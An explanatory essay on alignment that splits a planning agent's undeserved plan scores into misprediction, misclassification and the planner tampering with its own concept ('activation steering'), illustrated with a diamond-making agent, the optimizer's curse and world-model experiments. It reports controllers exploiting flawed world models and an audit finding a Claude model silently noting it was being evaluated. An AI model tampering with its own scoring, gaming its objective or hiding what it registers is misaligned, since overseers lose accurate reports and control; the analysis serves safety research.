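# Three ways a planner can go wrong when it optimizes its own concept

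## Planners, world models and concepts used as goals

AI alignment is the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend. Some of this work deals with systems that plan by predicting the results of different courses of action, scoring the predictions, and carrying out the course with the best score. One proposal is to score the predictions with a concept the system has already learned, much as an image-recognition network learns to respond to dogs. A plan can then get an undeserved high score in three ways. The prediction may be wrong, the concept may give the wrong score to a correctly predicted outcome, or the planning process may raise the score the concept gives without bringing about anything the concept stands for. Most of the writing on these errors is argument, much of it on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, but there is also some formal theory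 and a smaller body of experiments.

### One planning step

Suppose a company builds an agent to make diamonds. Diamonds are a useful example because a chemist can define one exactly (carbon atoms, each bonded to four neighbours in a repeating lattice), so there is no dispute about what the designers meant. The agent runs a laboratory with a stock of graphite, a furnace and a high-pressure press. Its planner generates candidate plans and picks one by its score. Its world model, which it learned from data, predicts what would happen if the agent carried out a plan. Its network also contains a concept of diamond, an internal representation that responds to diamonds, and the designers use this concept to score the plans.

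In a single planning step, the planner proposes several plans: heat the graphite in a sealed furnace, squeeze it together with a molten metal at roughly 55,000 atmospheres and 1,400 °C for several days, or leave everything switched off. The world model predicts hot graphite for the furnace, a few small yellowish crystals for the press, and no change for the idle laboratory. The concept takes each predicted outcome as input and returns a number, say 0.03, 0.91 and 0.01. The planner chooses the press because its predicted outcome scores highest.

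If $W(p)$ is the outcome that the world model predicts for plan $p$, and $C$ is the concept's score, the planner looks for the plan with the largest $C(W(p))$. Actual diamonds don't appear in this expression. The agent acts on the score of a prediction, before the plan has produced any diamonds.

A capable planner would rarely write out whole plans and rank them. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, illustrates this in *What’s General-Purpose Search* (2022) with a trip to the grocery store. A person with a full calendar first looks for a free hour, then picks a shop near where they will be then, and never considers most of the possible trips. Wentworth defines a general-purpose search as one that takes a goal from a broad range of goals and returns a plan that does well on that goal. We can judge the search by scoring the plan's consequences, but the search itself need not score them.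 This changes little for the diamond agent, because however its planner arrives at the press, it is a good planner only to the extent that its plans score high on $C(W(p))$.

Inside a neural network, a concept is a pattern in the activations, the numbers that the network's units output while it processes an input. The pattern may be the output of one unit or a weighted sum over many, which researchers describe as a direction in activation space. Networks trained for prediction often have a unit or direction that responds to trees, and this happens across a fair variety of architectures and datasets. A model can also represent trees without any such variable. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, gives the example of a simulation of every molecule in a forest. The simulation includes everything there is to know about the trees, but none of its variables stands for "tree", so anyone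 who wanted to point to the trees would have to work out which molecules to count.

Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of a thing that keeps only the information relevant far away from it. The position of each cell in a trunk makes no usable difference to someone across the valley, because noise in between drowns out its effects. A predictor with limited capacity therefore does well to store the summary and discard the details of individual cells.

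*The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of a research programme, works through the clearest example, a gas in a box. Every collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about the molecules' velocities. After a short time, only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful for prediction, whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence. If different minds in the same world converge on the same summaries like this, a network's concept of diamond should resemble a chemist's. For gases the claim is ordinary physics, for trees and diamonds it is a hypothesis with some suggestive evidence, and for human values it is closer to a guess. In 2020 Wentworth put about 70% on the chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

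### Retargeting the search

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) bases a proposal on this picture. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Wentworth complained that people kept saying their alignment schemes would work much better with great interpretability tools, and argued that such tools would make the schemes unnecessary. One could instead find the system's internal concept for a good target, find its internal search, and rewire the search to aim at that concept. Wentworth called this "Just Retarget the Search". Suppose training had left the laboratory agent with a search aimed at its supervisor's approval. Retargeting would mean finding the diamond concept and making it the search's target in place of approval.

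The method is attractive because it would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that training leaves a system with a different goal from the one its designers trained it for. The outer alignment problem, choosing a goal worth pursuing, would remain. Wentworth did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal, and offered it mainly as a baseline for thinking about what remains unsolved.

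One of the proposal's two assumptions is that natural abstraction holds well enough for the system to have a concept that matches the target. Diamonds are an easy case. Wentworth guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in a network's internal language than "human values". A reader of the 2025 plan objected that love and humour may be natural concepts only for minds built like human ones.

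The other assumption is that training produces a search whose goal one can replace. Wentworth argues that training tends to find solutions that need few parameters, because these leave the other parameters free to vary and so take up more of the space of possible networks. A system that has to solve many kinds of problem can save parameters by using one general search in place of many special routines. Searching also involves breaking a problem into subproblems, and a routine that the system can call on any subproblem has to accept a new goal each time. This argument is theoretical and isn't based on measurements of what networks contain.

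Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the systems worth worrying about would probably not contain such a search. A model might well compare ten plans, or a million, and take the best, but most of the work would be in selecting which plans to compare, and a new scoring rule would not change that selection. Shah saw a related problem for a model that used something like A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. A* depends on a heuristic, a quick estimate of each point's distance from the goal, so a new goal would require a new heuristic.

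Wentworth answered that general methods for producing heuristics exist. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze makes straight-line distance a usable guide to any exit. Another commenter gave an example that counts against this answer. The chess engine Stockfish is fast because it has specialised knowledge of which moves tend to win, and that knowledge would help little in a game where the aim was to have as many pawns as possible.

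The two moved somewhat closer. Wentworth explained that the plan was to replace only the goal of the outermost search, which could still set itself subproblems. Shah agreed that a trained program could plausibly have that architecture, but still expected real systems to be tuned to the domains they were trained on, with search in a minor role. They also disagreed about whether anyone could easily retarget an adult human, given a full understanding of the brain and the power to edit it. Shah doubted it, while Wentworth thought one basically could, though the result would be quite different from a human. A later critic of the plan noted that people have a retargetable search in the sense that they can decide to work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes. The critic argued, rightly it seems, that this doesn't imply the brain has a slot where somebody could write a new lifetime goal.

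Shah's doubt applies less when the designers write the planner themselves. In model-based reinforcement learning, programmers build a search that runs over a learned world model, so the design includes a place to specify a goal. The diamond agent is easiest to picture as this kind of system.

Retargeting is still Wentworth's plan. As in earlier versions, the last step in the December 31, 2025 version of *The Plan* is to search the AI's internal concepts for a good target, and Wentworth acknowledges that much has to be done first. The main result so far is the mathematical theory of natural latents. A natural latent is a variable that one can recover from many separate parts of a system and that accounts for the statistical dependence between those parts. The theory covers a good deal about what information a summary has to carry, but much less about how to represent it. Wentworth considers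 it a wide-open question how a trained network stores the structure of its surroundings.

The large laboratories have turned to more immediate goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted its focus from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could attack directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from seeking a full account of networks' mechanisms to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

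Translating activations into words has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in text and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. When they used the method to audit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model registered that it was being evaluated but did not say so, and other methods corroborated the finding. Lindsey explains that tools that inspect activations directly have become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss more of what goes on inside it.

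A tool like this can show what a network represents at a given moment. Retargeting also requires finding where the goal is stored and overwriting it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are legible as they are, and holds that researchers can now understand most of them in models of up to trillions of parameters. If so, finding the diamond concept may be easier than finding and overwriting the goal.

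### What a search does to a concept

Suppose the designers manage all of this, and the agent's planner now aims at the agent's own concept of diamond. That concept can be accurate enough for prediction and still fail as a goal, because the planner's search selects for cases where the concept is wrong. Training shaped the concept for prediction and tested it only on the sorts of things that appear in the data, such as rings, drill bits, gravel and broken glass. A jeweller who used it to sort the contents of a safe might find it right 999 times in a thousand. But a planner looks for the outcome that scores highest, rather than drawing outcomes at random from the world. If some odd arrangement of matter that nobody has ever photographed scores higher than any diamond, a thorough enough search will return that arrangement.

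Goodhart's law generalizes this observation. It says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. An earlier edition of Wentworth's plan, *The Plan* (2023), illustrates the law with a Soviet nail factory. The factory made huge numbers of useless thumbtacks when officials judged it by the number of nails, and big chunks of metal when they switched to weight. Wentworth adds that optimizing a score does little harm if the score stays close to what its designers meant for every possible outcome, because the top-scoring outcome will then be nearly as good as the best one available. The damage comes from outcomes where the score departs completely from what the designers meant.

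Neural networks are known to have such regions. An adversarial input is one designed to make a trained network give a wrong answer. For instance, changes too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with great confidence. The attacker finds these changes by searching for whatever moves the classifier's output most. A planner looking for plans that score highly on a concept searches in a similar way, even though nobody intends an attack. However, the attacker can adjust every pixel directly, whereas the planner can only change the outcomes its world model predicts by changing its plans.

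Some measures do hold up under optimization. *The Plan* gives the example of an engineer who wants to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio. Ensuring zero correlation between the leaked signal and the data inside isn't enough, because a clever adversary may still recover the data from subtler statistics. Zero mutual information rules out every kind of statistical dependence, so an adversary provably can't learn anything about the data from the signal. Wentworth takes this as evidence that some concepts have a formulation that holds up under any amount of search. Nobody has a comparable proof for a concept that a network learns in training.

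## The three errors defined by where the score goes wrong

When the diamond agent gives a plan a high score and no diamonds appear, its designers need to know which part to fix. They should fix the concept if it counts glass as diamond, but the world model if it assumes a pressure that the press can't reach. They can tell the errors apart by tracing the score from the number the planner registers to the diamonds the plan would actually produce, and finding the step where something goes wrong.

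### Splitting up an undeserved score

For a plan $p$, let $s(p)$ be the score the planner actually uses to compare $p$ with other plans. Let $\hat w$ be the outcome the world model predicts (the $W(p)$ of the earlier formula) and $w$ the outcome that would really follow. Let $c$ give the concept's score for an outcome, using the concept as it stands when the planner chooses. Let $v$ give the intended verdict, the score an outcome would get from someone judging by what the designers meant. For diamonds, $v$ is a competent chemist's count. Since $c$ and $v$ must be in the same units for the arithmetic, suppose the designers have rescaled the concept's output to a number of diamonds.

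The plan deserves a score of $v(w)$. The difference between the score it gets and the score it deserves splits into three parts:

$$s(p)-v(w)=[s(p)-c(\hat w)]+[c(\hat w)-v(\hat w)]+[v(\hat w)-v(w)]$$

The brackets measure, in order, activation steering by the planner, misclassification and misprediction. The equation holds for any numbers because $c(\hat w)$ and $v(\hat w)$ are each added once and subtracted once. It is an algebraic identity rather than a published theorem, and it splits the total into three errors without explaining what caused them.

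Misclassification is the difference between the concept's score and the chemist's score for the same predicted outcome. Misprediction is the difference between the chemist's scores for what the world model predicted and for what really happens. The world model can therefore be wrong about many things without adding to misprediction, as long as the chemist's score stays the same. If it predicts ten yellow crystals and the press makes ten colourless ones, the chemist counts ten diamonds both times, so the misprediction is zero.

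The bracket for activation steering looks as if it should always be zero, since the designers wanted the planner to register the concept's score for the predicted outcome. But suppose they wrote the planner to look for plans after which the concept will be highly active. The planner then predicts its own future activations along with the rest of the laboratory, and a plan that rewrites the concept to respond to everything gets an enormous score. A planner might also interfere while the scoring is still going on, for example with a plan whose evaluation overflows into the memory that holds the score. (Interpretability researchers use "activation steering" for something else, a technique in which people add vectors to a model's activations. Here the planner does the steering.)

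Current-concept evaluation means scoring every imagined future with the concept as it is now, rather than using the value the concept would output in that future. Under this rule, a planner gains nothing by planning to rewrite the concept, because the present version determines the score. The rule doesn't by itself prevent interference during the scoring.

The name "activation steering" covers slightly fewer cases than the bracket. If a cosmic ray flipped a bit and added 500 to a plan's score, $s(p)$ would differ from $c(\hat w)$, but this would not be steering. It would become steering if the planner started to favour plans that caused such faults.

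The verdict $v$ is also undefined in some cases. Even with diamonds, the designers may never have decided whether a film of diamond-like carbon or a gram of diamond dust counts. Without an intended verdict, nobody can say whether the concept has misclassified anything. Such cases would be far more common with a concept such as "human values".

### Four plans for getting diamonds

Suppose the agent has four plans. It could mine a small deposit, which the world model correctly predicts would yield 10 diamonds. It could try an untested synthesis, which the world model predicts would yield 40 diamonds but would actually yield 2. It could make 100 imitation stones. The world model would correctly predict the stones and their chemistry, but the concept would count every one as a diamond. Or it could alter the concept's reading so that it is 1,000 whatever the laboratory contains.

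| Plan | Registered score $s(p)$ | Concept's score for the prediction $c(\hat w)$ | Chemist's count of the prediction $v(\hat w)$ | Real diamonds $v(w)$ | Error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Mining | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | none |
| Untested synthesis | 40 | 40 | 40 | 2 | misprediction of 38 |
| Imitation stones | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | misclassification of 100 |
| Altering the reading | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | activation steering of 1,000 |

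At first the planner scores each plan by what its concept would output after the plan is carried out. The scores are 10, 40, 100 and 1,000. The planner picks the plan that scores 1,000, which is to edit the concept's network, and the designers get no diamonds. They then switch the planner to current-concept evaluation, which scores plans with the concept as it is now. The current concept gives 0 to a future laboratory with an edited network and no stones, so the highest remaining score is 100, for making imitation diamonds. The planner makes them, and the designers still have no real diamonds.

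The designers next repair the concept so that it agrees with the chemist. The imitations' score drops to 0, and the planner picks the synthesis, which actually yields 2 diamonds. Mining gets the highest score only after the designers also repair the world model so that it predicts 2 for the synthesis. The plans chosen at the four stages produce 0, 0, 2 and 10 real diamonds. The switch to current-concept evaluation worked as intended but didn't increase output, because the planner then chose another overrated plan.

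If only one kind of error is present, the designers can identify it by keeping an untouched copy of the original concept and applying it to what happened. After the synthesis, the copy gives 2 where the planner had registered 40, so the designers can detect the shortfall with the agent's own concept. After the imitations, the copy gives 100, as the planner expected, and the chemist is needed to find the mistake. After the tampering, the working concept gives 1,000 and the copy gives 0.

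An error reduces the number of diamonds the agent gets only if it changes the order of the plans, so a large error can be harmless. The synthesis is overrated by 38 in every version of the agent until the last repair, but this makes no difference while the imitations outrank it. An error can also affect every plan alike. If the concept counted each diamond twice, it would score mining at 20, a misclassification of 10, but the planner would make the same choices as with a correct count.

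When outcomes depend on chance, a single run can make a good forecast look wrong. Suppose the synthesis works one time in twenty, yielding 40 diamonds when it works and none otherwise, for an average of 2. If a run produced 40, a reckless forecast of 40 would look perfect, while a careful world model's prediction of 2 on average would look wrong whether the run produced 40 or 0. So $\hat w$ and $w$ should stand for the whole range of outcomes with their probabilities, and $c$ and $v$ should give average scores over that range. The equation still holds, and bad luck no longer counts as misprediction.

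### When the prediction and the concept are both wrong

Each bad plan in the table has one error, but a plan can have more than one. For example, the world model might predict that a cheap chemical process will make 50 stones, 25 of them diamonds and 25 of them moissanite, a silicon carbide gem that jewellers sell as a substitute. The concept counts both as diamonds, so it gives the prediction a score of 50. In reality the process would make 10 pieces of moissanite and no diamonds. The plan's score is 50 too high, partly because the world model predicted 25 diamonds that the process wouldn't make and partly because the concept counted the 25 predicted pieces of moissanite as diamonds.

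According to the equation, the misclassification is $50-25=25$ and the misprediction is $25-0=25$. But the equation replaces the concept with the chemist first, and then the predicted outcome with the real one. One could equally well do it the other way round:

$$c(\hat w)-v(w)=[c(\hat w)-c(w)]+[c(w)-v(w)]$$

Here the prediction error is the difference between what the concept gives the predicted stones and what it would give the real ones, $50-10=40$. The concept's error is its overcount of the real stones, $10-0=10$. The total is 50 both ways, but the concept's share has fallen from 25 to 10. The two versions differ by

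$$[c(\hat w)-v(\hat w)]-[c(w)-v(w)],$$

which is how much the concept's overcount changes between the predicted outcome and the real one. If the concept overcounts both by the same amount, the order makes no difference.

In an extreme case, the order of replacement decides whether the whole error counts as misclassification or misprediction. Suppose the agent plans to order 60 stones from a dealer. The world model predicts 60 imitations, which the concept would count as diamonds, but the dealer would send a bag of gravel, which the concept would correctly score at 0. Replacing the concept first attributes all 60 to misclassification, while replacing the prediction first attributes all 60 to misprediction. Both attributions are arithmetically correct, because repairing either part alone would bring the score down to 0. One could average the two orders, as economists do with the Shapley value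 when they divide a joint cost. This would attribute 30 to each part, which is fair in a sense, but no repair the designers could make would remove exactly 30.

Replacing the concept first has practical advantages. The planner has only the predicted outcome, so its choice depends on how the concept scores that prediction. The designers can also check this score before the agent acts by showing the prediction to a chemist, whereas $c(w)$ depends on an outcome that doesn't exist yet. And it seems better to measure the world model's mistakes in real diamonds than with a concept known to be faulty. The other order is also valid, so anyone who reports the two errors separately should state which order they used.

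Errors can also cancel. Suppose the world model predicts that another dealer would send 30 imitations, the concept counts them as 30 diamonds, and the dealer would actually send 30 real diamonds. The registered score is right, but it contains a misclassification of 30 and a misprediction of −30. A designer who checked only the total would find nothing wrong.

A planner can also be wrong about the effects of its own tampering. It might register 1,000 for a plan to edit the concept when the edit would actually crash the network. The world model fails to predict the crash but correctly predicts that there will be no diamonds, so $v(\hat w)$ and $v(w)$ are both 0 and the whole 1,000 still counts as activation steering. This seems right, since the planner chooses the plan for its effect on the reading whether or not the edit would work.

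Over time, one error can turn into another. Many reinforcement-learning agents have a value function, a learned estimate of how well things will go from a given state. Dyna-style agents also update this estimate with experience simulated by a model, so they need less real experience. But the model can generate states that don't exist in the environment. *Hallucinating Value*, a paper on how such agents fail, hypothesizes that updating the values of real states towards the values of these hallucinated states gives the agent misleading values for its actions.

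Suppose the diamond agent scores outcomes with a value function of this kind. Its world model simulates opening the press early and generates stones that overlap in space. The value function has never had feedback on anything like this, and happens to give it 70. Training then raises the value of an ordinary state, a half-open press, towards 70. A week later the world model predicts a half-open press correctly, but the agent still overrates it. Under the equation, the error now counts as misclassification, although it began with a false simulation. The equation shows where the score is wrong at the moment of choice, so the designers would have to look at the training history to find out why.

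A chemist couldn't say how many diamonds are in an impossible heap of overlapping stones, so $v(\hat w)$ may have no definite value. We can still compare the agent's score with the real result, but we can't say how much of the difference comes from misclassification and how much from misprediction.

### Planners without a separate prediction

The equation assumes that somebody can look at the predicted outcome before the concept scores it. This is fairly realistic for an agent described in the question thread *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to be Adversarially Robust?* One network predicts how the world responds to actions, another proposes actions likely to be good, and a value network estimates the expected value of a state. The agent chooses by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. The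 contributor who described the agent expected the rest of it to search out the value network's mistakes. An engineer could pause such an agent after the world model has run and examine the predicted state. This check is useful because an abnormally high value may also come from a false prediction that the value network scored correctly.

Another contributor objected to the term "planning module", arguing that the whole agent does the optimizing, much as GPT has no separate module for planning sentences. The first contributor replied that the term meant only a function the agent calls, which uses all three networks. The equation doesn't depend on who is right. Planning can be spread through the whole system, as long as one can still identify the score, the prediction and the concept.

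Even with separate networks, forecasting and scoring can overlap. A value network gives a high score to a state that will lead to something good, so it might give 40 to a press full of graphite because the press should produce diamonds next week. If the press then breaks down, the forecast was wrong, but the error is in the scoring network. The division works best when the world model predicts to the end of the plan and the concept scores only what the final state contains.

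MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given their rules, shows how far the blurring can go. It encodes the current position as a latent state, a list of numbers inside the network. One learned function takes this state and a possible move and produces the next latent state, and another estimates its value and suggests promising moves. Training requires the latent states to yield good predictions of rewards, values and moves, but not to contain a picture of the board, so a latent state three moves ahead needn't correspond to anything a person could check.

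If the diamond agent worked like this, it might imagine a plan whose latent state $h$ gets a score of 100. Perhaps $h$ correctly represents 100 imitation stones, and the scoring function counts them as diamonds. Perhaps $h$ wrongly represents 100 diamonds, and the scoring function scores them correctly. Or perhaps $h$ represents neither, and is a list of numbers that no real laboratory would produce but that the scoring function maps to 100. The designers can measure the total error by carrying out the plan and counting the diamonds, but without a separate $\hat w$ they can't divide it as the equation requires.

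They could try to build a decoder that translates $h$ into a description of a laboratory, and treat the description as the prediction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method for turning activations into text is roughly this kind of decoder. But the decoder can also be wrong. If $h$ represents imitations and the decoder describes them as diamonds, the chemist will approve the description, and a misclassification will look like a misprediction.

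The reverse order of substitution is more useful here. The designers can carry out the plan, let the agent observe the real result, and record the score it now gives, which supplies $c(w)$ without a decoder. The prediction error is the difference between the score the agent gave in imagination and the score it gives to the real result. The concept's error is the difference between the score for the real result and the chemist's count. Because the designers learn all this only after the agent has acted, the method suits a test laboratory better than a plan with irreversible effects.

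A theorem about world models offers limited help. It covers agents in fully observed environments that can pursue many simple goals, such as steering the environment into a given state. If such an agent does well enough across a sufficiently varied set of goals, its behaviour alone is enough to recover an approximate model of its environment, and the approximation improves as the agent gets better. A capable general agent therefore needs predictive knowledge, however tangled its network is. But an agent that only makes diamonds may not meet the theorem's conditions, and recovering a general model from behaviour doesn't identify the prediction behind a particular choice.

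The three definitions also require $\hat w$ to describe the state of the world, not just what the sensors will report. Suppose the world model predicts only images from the laboratory's camera, and the agent plans to tape a photograph of 100 diamonds over the lens. A chemist who sees only the predicted image will count 100 diamonds, so the equation gives a misprediction of 100 even though the world model correctly predicted what the camera would show. If the world model instead predicts the laboratory itself, with the photograph on the lens and an empty bench behind it, the chemist counts no diamonds, and any score above zero from the concept is a misclassification.

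### Why a missed plan is not a fourth error

A planner can also fail by never thinking of the best plan. Suppose a nearby deposit would yield 25 diamonds, but the fully repaired agent never considers mining it. The agent gives the plan to mine the small deposit a score of 10, carries it out and gets 10 diamonds. The designers end up with 15 fewer diamonds than they could have had, but all three brackets are zero because the chosen plan's score was accurate.

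The loss appears only when one compares two plans. Let $p^*$ be the best plan available, with real outcome $w^*$, and let $p$ be the plan the agent chooses. Then

$$v(w^*)-v(w)=[v(w^*)-s(p^*)]+[s(p^*)-s(p)]+[s(p)-v(w)].$$

The left side is the number of diamonds the agent misses out on. The bracket $v(w^*)-s(p^*)$ is how much the agent underrates the best plan, or would have underrated it if it had considered it. The bracket $s(p)-v(w)$ is how much it overrates the plan it chose, which the three-term equation divides up. The bracket $s(p^*)-s(p)$ measures search failure. If the planner picks the highest-scoring plan it considers, this bracket is positive only when it didn't consider $p^*$ and would have scored $p^*$ higher than its choice. For the richer deposit, the sum is $0+15+0$.

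The remedies also differ. More computing time may help an agent that has overlooked a good deposit. The original agent, however, produced no diamonds because it found three plans besides mining. If it had been too limited to think of those plans, it would have produced 10 diamonds.

### Earlier partial versions

People on LessWrong had already drawn several of these distinctions. In one discussion of an agent that wants a million dollars, a participant separated two ways the agent could fool itself. It could tamper with its own mind or senses, or it could print counterfeit money that its value function wrongly rates as highly as real money. The participant argued that a planner would reject tampering, because it judges the predicted future with its current value function, but would accept the counterfeits. These two cases match the distinction between activation steering and misclassification,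 and the argument against tampering uses current-concept evaluation. For the senses, that argument relies on a world model that predicts the deception itself. If the model predicted only camera images, spoofed senses would be much harder to rule out. The participant's distinction did not cover mispredictions.

A different comment, in a discussion of how to build a diamond-maximizing agent, did include them. It starts with a simulated world, where the agent has a perfect world model and a hand-written utility function, and then lists what could go wrong in reality: an imperfect world model, imperfect planning because of limited computing power, and an imperfect utility function. The imperfect world model corresponds to misprediction, the imperfect utility function to misclassification, and imperfect planning to the missed deposit. The list doesn't include activation steering.

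The writer added that errors in the model and the planning are inevitable but don't necessarily push the agent towards the wrong goal. That is true of the untested synthesis, since an agent that tries it is still trying to make diamonds, but it ends up with 2 when it could have had 10. The other person in the discussion was less confident, and expected the differences to add up once training pushed an AI hard towards something that had predicted diamonds well only in a narrower domain.

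In another exchange, a critic complained that a post had blurred two kinds of grader, the function that scores an agent's plans. One kind exists in the physical world, where the agent's actions can interfere with it, and the other compares plans inside the agent's head. The post's author replied that the argument concerned only the grader as a function of plans, and didn't assume an agent that wanted to maximize the grader's physical output. This reply sets aside activation steering but leaves misprediction and misclassification combined, because a function that grades plans has to predict what a plan would do as well as judge the result.

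## When the world model mispredicts the outcome

The untested synthesis got a score of 40 and would have made 2 diamonds. Every world model is wrong about some plans. The planner carries out only the plan with the highest score, and an overestimate makes a plan more likely to get that score. So even if the world model underrates plans about as often as it overrates them, overestimates are more common among the plans the planner carries out than among the plans it considers.

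Chess engines show the same effect. When two strong engines play each other, sometimes both calculate that they have a small advantage, but they can't both be right. *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world*, a forum essay on planning agents, explains that each engine heads for positions it rates highly, so the game moves towards positions where the two ratings disagree most.

### The optimizer's curse

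Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed the effect for decision-makers who rank their options by estimated value. Suppose the agent compares $n$ plans, and assume that its concept agrees with the chemist, so that mispredictions are the only errors. Plan $i$ would really produce $v_i$ diamonds, and the agent estimates $s_i$. Assume also that the estimates are unbiased, which means that each $s_i$ would average out to $v_i$ if engineers retrained the world model many times on fresh data. Let $a$ be the plan with the highest estimate and $b$ the plan that is really best. Then

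$$s_a-v_a\ \ge\ s_a-v_b\ \ge\ s_b-v_b.$$

The left inequality holds because $b$ has the highest true value, and the right one because $a$ has the highest estimate. On average $s_b-v_b$ is zero, since the choice of $b$ does not depend on the noise and its estimate is unbiased. So the chosen plan's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if the noise can change the choice. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof and several of Smith and Winkler's examples.

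The effect is easiest to calculate when all the plans are equally good and the errors are independent. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the overestimate is the average of the largest of $n$ random draws. That comes to $0.85\sigma$ for three plans and $1.54\sigma$ for ten. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates $2.51\sigma$ for a hundred, and an approximation by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, gives $3.24\sigma$ for a thousand and about $4.9\sigma$ for a million. If every plan would really yield 20 diamonds and $\sigma$ is 4, the agent expects about 26 diamonds from the best of ten plans, 30 from the best of a hundred and 33 from the best of a thousand. It gets 20 each time. (Heavy-tailed errors, where huge mistakes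 are less rare than under a normal distribution, make the overestimate grow faster.)

Real differences between the plans reduce the effect, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their simulation contained an error, and their *Correction to* the article (2007) gives new figures. With three plans whose true values are $\sigma$ apart, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by $0.54\sigma$ on average, compared with $0.22\sigma$ in the original article. When the gaps are $3\sigma$, the planner picks the best plan 98% of the time and the overestimate almost disappears. Errors that all the plans share also reduce the average overestimate, because they leave the ranking unchanged, while errors that tend to go in opposite directions increase it.

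When the plans are equally good, the agent gets fewer diamonds than it predicted but loses nothing, because no other plan would have done better. It loses diamonds when the world model is less accurate about some plans than about others. Suppose it considers 50 familiar plans that would each yield 20 diamonds and 50 experimental plans that would each yield 14. The errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 1 for the familiar plans and 4 for the experimental ones. The highest estimate will be about 22 among the familiar plans and about 23 among the experimental ones. The agent picks an experimental plan roughly six times in ten and gets 14 diamonds instead of 20, even though its estimate for each plan is unbiased.

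Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with what one expected beforehand. Suppose plans of a certain kind have true yields that vary around a mean $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$. The corrected estimate is then

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(s-m).$$

If $\tau$ is 2 for both kinds of plan, an estimate of 24 for an experimental plan shrinks to 16 and an estimate of 22 for a familiar plan shrinks to 21.6, so the agent chooses the familiar plan. With the right $m$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$, the curse disappears. Ben-Haim asks where the decision-maker is supposed to get these probabilities, and there may be no good answer for a kind of plan nobody has tried.

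We can also bound the planner's loss without using probabilities. If no estimate among the plans considered is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the planner loses at most $2\varepsilon$, because the best plan's estimate is at least $v_b-\varepsilon$, the chosen plan's estimate is at least as high, and the chosen plan's true yield is at most $\varepsilon$ below its estimate. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves a result of this kind for learned world models and criticises the common practice of judging them by their average prediction error. A model that is off by 0.1 diamonds on 999 plans and by 50 on one has an average error of only 0.15, but if the error of 50 is an overestimate of a worthless plan, the agent may well carry out that plan.

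### Experiments with learned world models

The best-known early example is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a version of the video game Doom where the player has to dodge fireballs, and trained a world model to predict the next frame and whether the player would die. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a small controller that survived as long as possible inside the world model. The score was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counted as solving the task.

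In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. The real game has no such loopholes. The world model predicted a range of possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controlled how randomly it drew from that range. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game.

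| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | n/a | 210 |

Raising the temperature made the world model's responses noisier, so tricks that relied on one exact response stopped working and the controller had to learn to dodge. Too much noise made the simulated game too hard to learn from, and Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only by testing in the real game. The row for 0.10 is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks, because at that temperature the simulated monsters never fired whatever the player did. Nearly any controller would have got a near-perfect score without finding a trick.

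In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tracked the error during the search. They used a simulated four-legged robot that has to cross a maze, and a world model that stayed fixed throughout. The planner started from random action sequences and adjusted them up to 90 times, each time in the direction that most reduced the predicted distance to the goal. Distances are measured between the world model's internal representations of images, so they have no everyday unit. At 720 saved moments, the researchers carried out plans from different stages of the search, resetting the simulator each time. The real distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first ten adjustments, and was 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the two grew from 8.6 to 16.7. The same measure scored both the predicted and the real outcomes, so the growing gap came from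 the predictions.

They then tested at 300 moments whether the world model could pick the best of eight plans. The plans came from the gradient search, from recordings of earlier behaviour, or from a generator trained on those recordings to propose actions for a given goal.

| Source of the eight plans | Real minus predicted distance | How often the world model picked the best plan | Real distance after the picked plan |
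|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient search | 17.4 | 12% | 24.3 |
| Recordings | 1.9 | 27% | 30.1 |
| Trained generator | 1.2 | 22% | 23.0 |

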